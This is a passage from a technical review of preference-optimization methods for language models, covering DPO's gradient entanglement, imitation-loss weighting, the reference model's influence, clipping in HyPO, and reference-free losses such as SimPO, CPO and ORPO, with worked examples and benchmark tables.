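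where $C$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the DPO weight $w$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap between the answers always grows. But each answer's own change also depends on the other answer's gradient, a dependence that the paper calls gradient entanglement.

The chosen answer's probability rises only if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected answer's probability falls only if the same inner product is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. When the inner product is between the two squared lengths, both probabilities move in the same direction. They fall together if the rejected answer has the longer gradient, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues observed often, and rise together if the chosen answer does. High cosine similarity between the gradients causes this problem because DPO is meant to move the two probabilities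 in opposite directions.

Much of the similarity comes from shared wording. In a simplified model of two answers that differ in one word, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues proved that a DPO step raises the probability of the chosen answer's version of that word, lowers the probability of the tokens after it, and leaves the probability of the tokens before it unchanged. The later tokens are the same in both answers and follow nearly the same text, so lowering their probability in the rejected answer also lowers it in the chosen one.

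They checked this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were only "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer's probability rose. It fell when they added "sentiment" to both answers, and fell further when they added "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine similarity between the answers' gradients also grew with the length of the shared ending. But in these last two cases, the measured gradients still met the condition under which the chosen answer's probability should rise. The researchers suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The experiment therefore supports the link between shared words and displacement better than it supports the exact threshold.

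The two papers seem to disagree about one-token answers because they make different assumptions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues proved that DPO raises the chosen token's probability in this case if training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden embedding fixed. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, training also changes the hidden embedding, which is how "No" can lose probability to "Yes".

### What the imitation term changes

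Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answer multiplies $g_w$ by $\beta w+\alpha$, while $g_l$ keeps its multiplier of $\beta w$. With $k=1+\alpha/(\beta w)$, the two conditions become

$$g_w\cdot g_l<k\,\|g_w\|^2\ \text{ (chosen rises)},\qquad g_w\cdot g_l<\tfrac1k\,\|g_l\|^2\ \text{ (rejected falls)}$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Suppose $g_w=(2,1)$ and $g_l=(4,-1)$, so that the squared lengths are 5 and 17 and the inner product is 7. With $\beta=0.1$ and $w$ at its starting value of one half, the changes per unit of step size are:

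| α | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO alone) | −0.10 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| 0.05 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.3 | +1.40 | +1.60 | −0.20 |

Only values of $\alpha$ between 0.02 and about 0.07 make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. Above 0.2, the gap between them shrinks because imitating the chosen answer raises the rejected one's probability even faster. Pang and colleagues saw a milder case of the same effect when plain imitation of correct solutions also made incorrect ones more probable.

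The useful range of $\alpha$ is proportional to $w$, so it also shifts during training. If the gradients stay the same, the range is 0.004 to 0.014 when $w$ has fallen to 0.1, so an $\alpha$ that started inside the range may end up far above it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues instead propose rescaling the two gradients to equal length, which satisfies both conditions unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction.

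Their comparison of nine preference losses supports the first half of the analysis. On TL;DR, a dataset of human judgements about summaries, plain DPO tended to lower the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers. The losses with an explicit imitation term consistently raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, as did DPO-Positive, which includes a penalty.

### Displacement in refusal training

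Displacement can be dangerous when the chosen answers are refusals. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from the model and had a judge model label each one as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other answers and used a reward model to break ties.

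DPO on these pairs had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, so the training mostly pushed the models away from one refusal and towards another that they represented in nearly the same way. Probability moved to answers of the opposite kind, as it did with "No" and "Never".

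Adding an imitation term on the chosen answers prevented the drop in refusal rates, but discarding the troublesome pairs worked better. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates by more than the imitation term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many different models also caused no displacement.

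The difference may arise because both answers to some prompts were harmful. On those pairs, the imitation term trains the model to copy the less bad answer, whereas the filter tends to remove pairs whose answers are of the same kind. The experiment measured only how often the models refused unsafe requests, so it doesn't show whether either remedy would also make them refuse harmless ones.

### Effects on benchmark scores

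Pang and colleagues popularized the combined loss with their results on Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. They gave it school maths problems from GSM8K and sampled 30 solutions to each. They then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, which produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They used similar procedures for multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge and competition problems from MATH. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round of training.

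| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the imitation term to DPO raised the GSM8K score by 11.3 points. Imitating the chosen solutions before DPO did not have the same effect, apparently because DPO then undid it. The log-probability of the chosen solutions rose with the imitation term but fell during plain DPO, especially when training started from the model that had already imitated them. A model that began with imitation and then trained on the combined loss also scored 73.1%, so the first stage did not improve the score.

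The advantage over the best other method on each benchmark is smaller, at 7.9 points on GSM8K, 1.3 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH. Imitation alone produces more than four fifths of the improvement on MATH, and plain DPO produces none of it.

Repeating the procedure with fresh solutions from the newly trained model raised the GSM8K score to 78.0%, then 81.1% and finally 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs within the first round gave only 74.8%. Repeated sampling therefore contributed substantially to the overall gain from 55.6% to 81.6%, as did the imitation term.

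Pang and colleagues took most of their pairs from the model itself, so both answers in a pair started out fairly probable. They doubted whether the term would be necessary for pairs from other sources, and they left open whether the method would work on general instructions with no clear best answer.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that second case in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with imitation weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The best weight was 0.03. It raised the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, from 24.3% to 26.1%, but left the raw win rate at 21.9%.

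This gain is small and probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best of five weights on the same benchmark they reported. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 22% also has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Ranking accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. On the same tests, their own method, which changes how DPO uses the reference model, reached 28.8% and 28.5%.

Cho and colleagues tested the term on both kinds of task, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts that tests how well a model follows instructions.

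| Model and benchmark | DPO | DPO with imitation term | DPO-Positive | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IFEval | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

The imitation term slightly improved instruction following and slightly worsened maths, the reverse of what Pang and colleagues' result would suggest. With one run per configuration, differences of less than a point could easily be noise. Still, there was no gain close to 11 points on GSM8K. The source of the pairs may explain this. Cho and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a ready-made dataset of reasoning problems, while Pang and colleagues used their model's own correct and incorrect attempts at GSM8K problems. The models also differed in size by a factor of 140.

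### Imitation as protection against an unreliable reward

The gradient analysis treats the imitation term as a fix for DPO. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same term from a different problem, overoptimization, in which training exploits errors in a learned reward. A finite set of comparisons contains little information about answers unlike those in the data, so a reward model may rate some of them far too highly, and a language model that maximises this reward will drift towards them.

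Their remedy is to assume the worst about whatever the comparisons leave uncertain. Let $L_D(r)$ measure how badly a reward model $r$ fits the comparisons, and let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be a baseline source of answers, such as the chosen answers in the dataset. The language model $\pi$ solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{base}})-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L_D(r)\Big\}$$

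where $y$ comes from $\pi$ and $y_{\text{base}}$ from the baseline. An imaginary opponent chooses the reward model. It looks for one that makes the language model's answers seem worse than the baseline's, but it pays a price in $L_D$ for contradicting the comparisons. A strange answer that no rater has seen gets no benefit of the doubt, because the opponent can give it a low reward at little cost.

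The derivation then takes three steps. Under suitable conditions the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter, so one can solve for the language model first. For any fixed reward, the best model has the known form from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Writing the reward in terms of that model turns $L_D$ into the DPO loss and turns the baseline's reward into an imitation loss. Apart from a constant, what remains is

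$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\,L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta)$$

The imitation weight $\alpha$ is therefore $\eta\beta$, and the imitation loss applies to the baseline answers. This is what the paper's subtitle means by calling the SFT loss an implicit adversarial regularizer.

An example with three answers shows the benefit of adding imitation. Let the true rewards of answers a, b and c be 1, 0.5 and 0, and let the reference model give them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The only comparison prefers a to b. Giving b zero probability minimises the DPO loss however a and c share the rest, so one solution gives a and c a probability of 0.5 each. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference model, so fully minimising the preference loss has made the model worse. If the loss also includes imitation of a, with any positive weight, the only solution gives a all the probability,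 for an average reward of 1.

The main theorem concerns how far the trained model's true average reward falls short of that of a competing model. With high probability, this gap is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward lies within the set of reward models under consideration and between 0 and some maximum $R$.
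- The comparisons cover the competing model's answers and the baseline's well enough. They need not cover bad answers.
- The set of reward models is compact and has a property close to convexity, which permits the exchange of maximum and minimum.
- Training finds the exact solution.

The coverage assumption is fairly mild and amounts to a guarantee that the model will do about as well as anything the data could support. The last two assumptions are harder to satisfy with a real network, since the functions a fixed-size network can represent don't generally form a convex set, and training stops before reaching a minimum. The constant also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 14 when $R=1$ and over 22,000 when $R=5$, so the bound is of little use for predicting a particular model's performance.

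The theorem predicts how the weight should change with the number of comparisons, $N$. It sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so $\alpha=\eta\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With four times as many comparisons, the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ should halve. This is because more data determine the reward better, so the model needs less protection from errors in the reward.

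Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma. After training, both models gave the chosen answers notably higher log-probabilities than under plain DPO. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to DPO's in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons, both within about one and a half standard errors of an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate rose from 21.15% to 23.28%, and its raw win rate rose from 17.27% to 21.01%. For the Gemma model, both rates rose by less than 0.2 points.

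A second version of the Gemma model, trained with an averaged imitation loss, improved from 45.3% to 49.9% on GSM8K and from 43.9% to 46.3% on the harder form of a Python programming test. Its score did not change on the normal form of that test and fell by 0.2 points on ARC-Challenge.

### The weight as the price of a limit

One can also interpret $\alpha$ as a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a constraint into a penalty. Suppose a developer wants the lowest possible DPO loss but insists that the imitation loss stay at or below some limit $c$. The Lagrangian of this problem is

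$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\big(L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta)-c\big)$$

Since $\alpha c$ doesn't depend on the parameters, minimising this is the same as minimising the weighted sum. Tightening the limit $c$ by a small amount raises the best achievable DPO loss by the multiplier $\alpha$ times that amount.

In the fully opposed wine dispute with $\beta=0.1$, requiring the essay to keep at least half the probability sets a limit of 0.693, which corresponds to a weight of 0.1. Requiring at least 94.3% sets a limit of 0.059, which corresponds to a weight of 1. A developer may find it easier to decide how probable the essay should stay than to choose a weight directly.

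When the chosen answer is the demonstration, there is no trade-off between the imitation and preference losses on a single pair, because one model can minimise both. There can be a trade-off over a whole dataset, for instance if one prompt's chosen answer resembles another's rejected answer. The relative weight of the losses also affects the model's state when training stops, so a weight tuned for one training run may suit another poorly even if the losses are identical.

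DPO-Positive comes closer to enforcing a limit, because its penalty disappears once the chosen answer has recovered, whereas an ordinary imitation term keeps pulling.

### How much imitation different tasks need

The published weights look very different, partly because papers define them differently. To make them comparable, the last column below gives the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ for a 200-token answer, with both losses summed over tokens.

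| Source and task | Published weight | Imitation loss | β | How the authors chose the weight | Summed α/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, maths and science | 1 | Averaged | 0.1 | Best of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 | 0.05 |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues, chat | 0.03 | Probably averaged | 0.01 or 0.1 | Best of five on AlpacaEval | 0.015 or 0.0015 |
| Liu and colleagues, chat (Mistral) | 0.005 | Summed | 0.01 | Held-out data | 0.005 or 0.5 |
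| Liu and colleagues, chat (Gemma) | 0.005 | Summed | 0.05 | Held-out data | 0.005 or 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, maths and coding tests | 0.2 | Averaged | 0.5 | No search described | 0.001 or 0.002 |
| Cho and colleagues, instructions and maths | 1 | Summed in the formula | 0.1 | Fixed in advance | 10, or 0.05 if averaged |

Yuan, Yu and colleagues write the imitation loss as a sum over tokens, but they probably used the average per token. They report that at a weight of 0.5, the imitation term was about as large as the DPO term when training began. DPO starts at 0.693, so the unweighted imitation loss must have been about 1.4. For a 200-token answer, a summed loss of 1.4 would require the model to predict each token with over 99% probability, which is implausible, whereas an average of 1.4 per token is ordinary. We list two ratios for this paper because they searched over two values of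 $\beta$.

Liu and colleagues report an $\eta$ of 0.005, and their formula multiplies $\eta$ by $\beta$. The imitation weight for the Mistral model would then be 0.00005, a hundredth of the 0.005 in Hugging Face's recipe for the same method. The table gives the ratio under both readings.

Tasks with a single right answer may benefit more from imitation, because a solution that reaches the correct result is worth copying, while a chosen answer in open-ended chat may only be the better of two mediocre ones. The two weight searches fit this. The ratio that Pang and colleagues selected for reasoning problems is 3 to 33 times larger than the one Yuan, Yu and colleagues selected for chat.

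But the searches covered mostly different ranges. Pang and colleagues tried no imitation weight below 0.25, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues tried none above 0.5, a limit they set because they thought imitation should not dominate. Neither group tested the other's preferred weight. Pang and colleagues also tuned their weight on GSM8K alone and reused it for the other two benchmarks.

The remaining results don't settle the question. Liu and colleagues gained 4.6 points on GSM8K with a ratio at least 25 times smaller than Pang and colleagues', so a maths benchmark can improve with very little imitation. Cho and colleagues used the same nominal weight as Pang and colleagues and gained nothing on GSM8K. Two other differences in Pang and colleagues' setup could explain their large gain. The model itself wrote most of the solutions, and the solutions' results matched an answer key. A fair test would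 train one model on both kinds of task, with weights from 0.01 to 2 and pairs from the same source.

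## How the reference model carries imitation into preference training

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the imitation loss but not the influence of the demonstrations, because the reference model has usually learned from them. If the reference model makes the essay on wine stains far more probable than the short answer, the raters' preference for the short answer must be strong enough to overcome those odds before the trained model will favor it.

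### The reward gap that reverses a ranking

The best model under the RLHF loss has the form that DPO builds on:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. At the optimum, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reference model is the same for every answer. An answer with a higher reward gains probability until the penalty cancels its advantage.

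For the essay (A) and the short answer (B), the rescaling factor cancels, so the log-odds $u$ of B against A are

$$u=u_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r_B-r_A}{\beta}$$

The short answer (B) overtakes the essay (A) only if its reward advantage exceeds $\beta$ times the log of the reference model's odds against it. If the reference model makes the essay 20 times as probable as the short answer, the log of the odds is about 3, so at $\beta=0.1$ the advantage must exceed 0.30. An advantage of 0.2 leaves the essay about 2.7 times as probable as the short answer, and an advantage of 0.4 makes the short answer about 2.7 times as probable as the essay.

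*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests this prediction in a small simulation. One answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that they tie at $\beta=0.25/1.9$, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the answer with the higher reference probability won at $\beta=0.15$, and the one with the higher reward won at $\beta=0.10$.

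When two answers have equal rewards, no value of $\beta$ changes their odds. This is common in mathematics, where a correct solution typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the best model under the RLHF loss does too. To remove this inheritance, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward of every answer above a quality threshold to

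$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

where $z$ is the good answer that the reference model makes most probable. The extra term cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in the formula for the best model, so all the good answers end up equally probable.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model gives the prior odds, and the reward is evidence that multiplies them by $\exp((r_B-r_A)/\beta)$. They also explain that the prior preserves the variety of the original model's answers. Without the KL penalty, the model that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward measures human preferences perfectly.

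The KL penalty differs from an imitation loss, even one computed on answers sampled from the reference model. The penalty averages over the new model's answers, so it mainly discourages making rare answers common, whereas an imitation loss averages over the demonstrations and mainly discourages making common answers rare. If an imitation loss on the reference model's answers replaces the penalty at the same weight $\beta$, answers A and B tie when B's reward exceeds A's by $2\beta(p_A-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their reference probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$ and reference odds of 20 to 1 in favour of A, this gap is 0.18, compared with 0.30 under the KL penalty. At odds of a million to one, the gap is 1.38 under the KL penalty but still below 0.2 under the imitation loss. The KL penalty therefore protects a heavily favoured answer much better than imitating the same model would.

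### The share of raters that reverses a ranking

In DPO, the share of raters who prefer B takes the place of the reward gap. Chen and colleagues proved that if the data contain the true share $\rho$, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, perfect training gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

B wins if $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma(-\beta u_{\text{ref}})$. The table gives this threshold for several reference models.

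| Reference log-odds of B | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −3 (20 to 1 against) | 51% | 57% | 95% |
| −30 | 57% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| −100 | 73% | over 99.99% | nearly 100% |

At log-odds of −3, a modest majority of raters is enough when $\beta=0.1$, but they must be almost unanimous when $\beta=1$. The values in the lower rows are realistic for whole answers, since log-odds of −30 over 200 tokens average only −0.15 per token. Pan and colleagues derived a target that also includes the reference odds, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

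Most datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's. DPO then treats $\rho$ as 1, and the formula gives B infinite odds whatever the reference model's odds were. With enough training, a sufficiently flexible model would reverse every wrong ranking. The reference model still affects how far training has to go before that happens.

It also affects the outcome when the total includes an imitation loss. In the fully opposed wine dispute, the balance equation puts the tie at

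$$\alpha=2\beta\,\sigma(\beta u_{\text{ref}})$$

When the reference model has log-odds of −3 instead of being neutral, the imitation weight that A needs to tie falls from 0.1 to 0.085 at $\beta=0.1$, and from 1 to 0.095 at $\beta=1$. A tilted reference model thus limits how much a larger $\beta$ can help the preference signal. At these odds, the required weight peaks at about 0.19, when $\beta$ is about 0.43, and drops to 0.0007 at $\beta=3$. Beyond the peak, the stronger pull toward the reference model outweighs the larger DPO gradient.

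### Why DPO leaves wrong rankings in place

A pair is pessimistic if the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues calculated how far the DPO loss must fall before such a pair is ranked correctly. If the reference log-odds favour the rejected answer by $c$, the pair's loss must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or below. With $\beta=0.1$, it must fall from 0.693 to 0.554 for $c=3$, and to 0.049 for $c=30$. A training run can therefore lower the average loss considerably and still leave most pessimistic pairs misranked.

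They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, then compared the rankings of 1,000 training pairs before and after. For Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The pairs hardest to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones, as expected if log-odds accumulate over tokens.

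The reference model's odds don't rule out much higher ranking accuracy. The four open models ranked only 40 to 42% of one validation set correctly, but Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would have raised this to between 93% and 99%, at the median of the $\beta$ values they considered. The main obstacle is therefore how far training has to move the odds, and the DPO gradient shrinks as they move.

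Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this shrinkage premature satisfaction. Written out, the DPO weight on a pair is

$$w=\sigma\big(-\beta(u-u_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $u$ is now the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. In their example, $\beta=1$, the reference log-odds are −3 and the current log-odds are −1. The odds against the chosen answer have fallen from 20 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, so the ranking is still wrong. But the weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.119, because the model has improved on the reference by 2. Without the reference term, the weight would be 0.731, about six times as large.

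The effect in the example is large because $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight is still 0.45, and removing the reference term raises it only to 0.52. Premature satisfaction matters at small $\beta$ only when the log-odds are correspondingly large, which can happen with long answers.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found a similar mismatch using average log-probability per token. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs where DPO had improved the chosen answer's odds relative to the reference model, the rejected answer still had the higher average.

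A better reference model doesn't remove the problem. Yuan, Yu and colleagues computed the reference log-odds on the whole UltraFeedback training set for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a fine-tuned one, and one that had also had preference training. Even with the last, about 45% of the pairs were pessimistic. But they summed log-probabilities without correcting for length, so some of these pairs may be pessimistic only because the chosen answer is longer.

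### Clipping the reference model's odds

Yuan, Yu and colleagues propose a small change to DPO, called Hybrid-DPO (HyPO). It ignores the reference model on pessimistic pairs and keeps it on all others:

$$L_{\text{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u-\max(0,u_{\text{ref}})]\big)$$

On a pair with reference log-odds of −3, the loss is now computed as if the reference model were neutral, so the weight stays above one half until the ranking is correct. The loss is the same as before for a pair with reference log-odds of +3.

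If raters disagree about the same two answers, this rule removes only part of the reference model's influence. Suppose the reference model's log-odds of B over A are −3 and $\beta=1$. HyPO clips the reference term when a rater picks B but keeps it when a rater picks A. Setting the total gradient to zero shows that about 66% of raters must pick B for the trained model to find it as likely as A, compared with 95% under DPO and 50% with no reference model.

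To isolate the effect of clipping, the researchers trained two copies of the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, one with DPO and one with HyPO. Both runs used the fine-tuned model as the reference, $\beta=0.01$, and the same learning rate. The chosen answer was more probable on 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and on 60.4% after HyPO. On the AlpacaEval prompts, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. Clipping helped on both measures, but HyPO still ranked about 40% of the held-out pairs wrongly.

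The paper's main results come from a stronger recipe. It replaces the reference model with one already trained on preferences and subtracts a margin of 10 from the log-odds, so the chosen answer must beat the rejected one by more. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the Llama-3-8B model that started from supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% |
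| HyPO, clipping only | 28.8% |
| HyPO with the margin | 29.3% |
| HyPO with the better reference model | 33.2% |
| HyPO with both | 34.7% |

Clipping alone accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points between DPO and the full recipe. The paper's reported average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO reflects all three changes together. Its ablation doesn't include a DPO model with the same better reference and margin, so we can't tell how much those two would have helped without clipping.

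Clipping is one of several ways to weaken the reference model's influence. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO term unchanged and adds a penalty on the answer the reference model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Chen and colleagues instead multiplied the reference log-odds by a factor between 0 and 2. A smaller factor makes wrong rankings easier to correct, but ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the factor was larger.

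### Losses without a reference model

Other methods drop the reference model altogether. Write $\ell$ for an answer's log-probability, $\bar\ell$ for its average per token, and $\bar p=e^{\bar\ell}$.

| Method | Preference loss | Added imitation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple preference optimization (SimPO) | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l)-\gamma\big)$ | None |
| Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)$ | Summed, with weight α |
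| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | $-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\bar p_w}{1-\bar p_w}-\log\frac{\bar p_l}{1-\bar p_l}\Big)$ | Averaged, with weight α |

SimPO's $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer must beat the rejected one. While the ranking is wrong, the gradient weight is at least $\sigma(\gamma)$, or 0.73 for $\gamma=1$, so it can't shrink toward zero before the ranking is correct. CPO and ORPO replace the reference model with an explicit imitation loss on the chosen answer. ORPO's usual formula weights the preference term instead of the imitation term, so $\alpha$ here is the reciprocal of the published weight. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched published ORPO weights from 0.1 to 1, which correspond to $\alpha$ from 10 to 1.

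Meng and colleagues compared these methods with DPO, starting each from the same fine-tuned model. These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" means they did the supervised fine-tuning themselves, and "Instruct" means they started from a developer's released chat model.

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3 Base | Llama-3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
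| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO did best everywhere, but CPO and ORPO did worse than DPO everywhere, so removing the reference model isn't enough to explain SimPO's advantage. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens seems to matter more. When Meng and colleagues summed them instead, SimPO's win rate fell to 11.9% on Mistral Base and 19.1% on Mistral Instruct, well below DPO's, and the model produced long, repetitive text. The reference model partly protects DPO from this problem because long answers have low probabilities under both the trained model and the reference model, so much of the effect of length cancels in the ratio.

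The size of SimPO's lead is also uncertain. Yuan, Yu and colleagues repeated much of this comparison and got 22.6% for DPO on Mistral Base and 24.3% on Llama-3 Base, 6 to 7.5 points above the figures in the table. SimPO's scores were also higher than in the table, and it still beat DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved ORPO's imitation loss into a separate first stage, then tuned each method over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. With this tuning, no method clearly beat DPO. Results depended more on whether a loss compared the two answers or scored each one separately than on whether it used a reference model.

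Even without a reference term, a model can stay close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model after SimPO, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data, and the general robustness of language models. Imitation then influences the result through the initial parameters, but no term in the loss penalizes moving away from them. Meng and colleagues warn that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while producing degenerate text, although they didn't see this with proper tuning.

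Some reinforcement learning runs also drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows a run on OLMo-2-7B with $\beta=0$, where the reward came from automatic checks of the answers. Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. The lecture describes this as a healthy run. Such checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the model close to the reference.

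### When the reference model is right and the label is wrong

The case for clipping or dropping the reference model depends on the labels being right. Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other answer, HyPO trains the model towards the error more strongly than DPO would.

Wrong labels are probably common. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which pairs of annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. If every annotator independently picks the better answer with the same probability, 68% agreement implies that each is right 80% of the time.

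In the Bayesian reading, a label from such an annotator multiplies the odds by 4. If the reference model's 20 to 1 odds for the rejected answer were a fair prior on which answer is better, that answer would still be ahead by 5 to 1 after the label. DPO with $\beta=1$ and a true rater share of 80% has the same 5 to 1 odds as its target. Setting $\beta=0.1$ is equivalent to counting the same evidence ten times, which raises the factor of 4 to the tenth power and puts the annotator's choice ahead by about 52,000 to 1.

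A language model's probabilities are a poor guide to quality because they also depend on length and on how common a phrasing is. If 45% of pairs are pessimistic, meaning the reference model favors the rejected response, then the model agrees with the labels only 55% of the time. Suppose the labels are 80% accurate and the labels and the reference model err independently. The label is then right on about 74% of the pessimistic pairs. However, the 80% comes from other datasets, and the share of wrong labels could be much higher among the pairs where the reference model most strongly favors the rejected response. HyPO ignores the reference model on those pairs, as it does on all pessimistic pairs, whereas DPO gives the model the most influence on them.

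## Measured conflict between imitation and reward gradients

Most of the gradients in the examples so far were invented. Several groups have measured the gradients from imitation and reward training in real language models, and some report that the two conflict severely. But most of their figures are close to what two unrelated gradients would produce.

### When a joint step raises one of the losses

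Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two losses, with any mixing weight already included. A small step of size $\eta$ along $-(g_1+g_2)$ changes the second loss by about

$$\Delta L_2\approx-\eta\,\big(\|g_2\|^2+g_1\cdot g_2\big)$$

as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, set out for reward and imitation losses. The second loss rises only if the gradients conflict and $g_1$ is long enough:

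$$\cos(g_1,g_2)<0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_2\|}>\frac{1}{|\cos(g_1,g_2)|}$$

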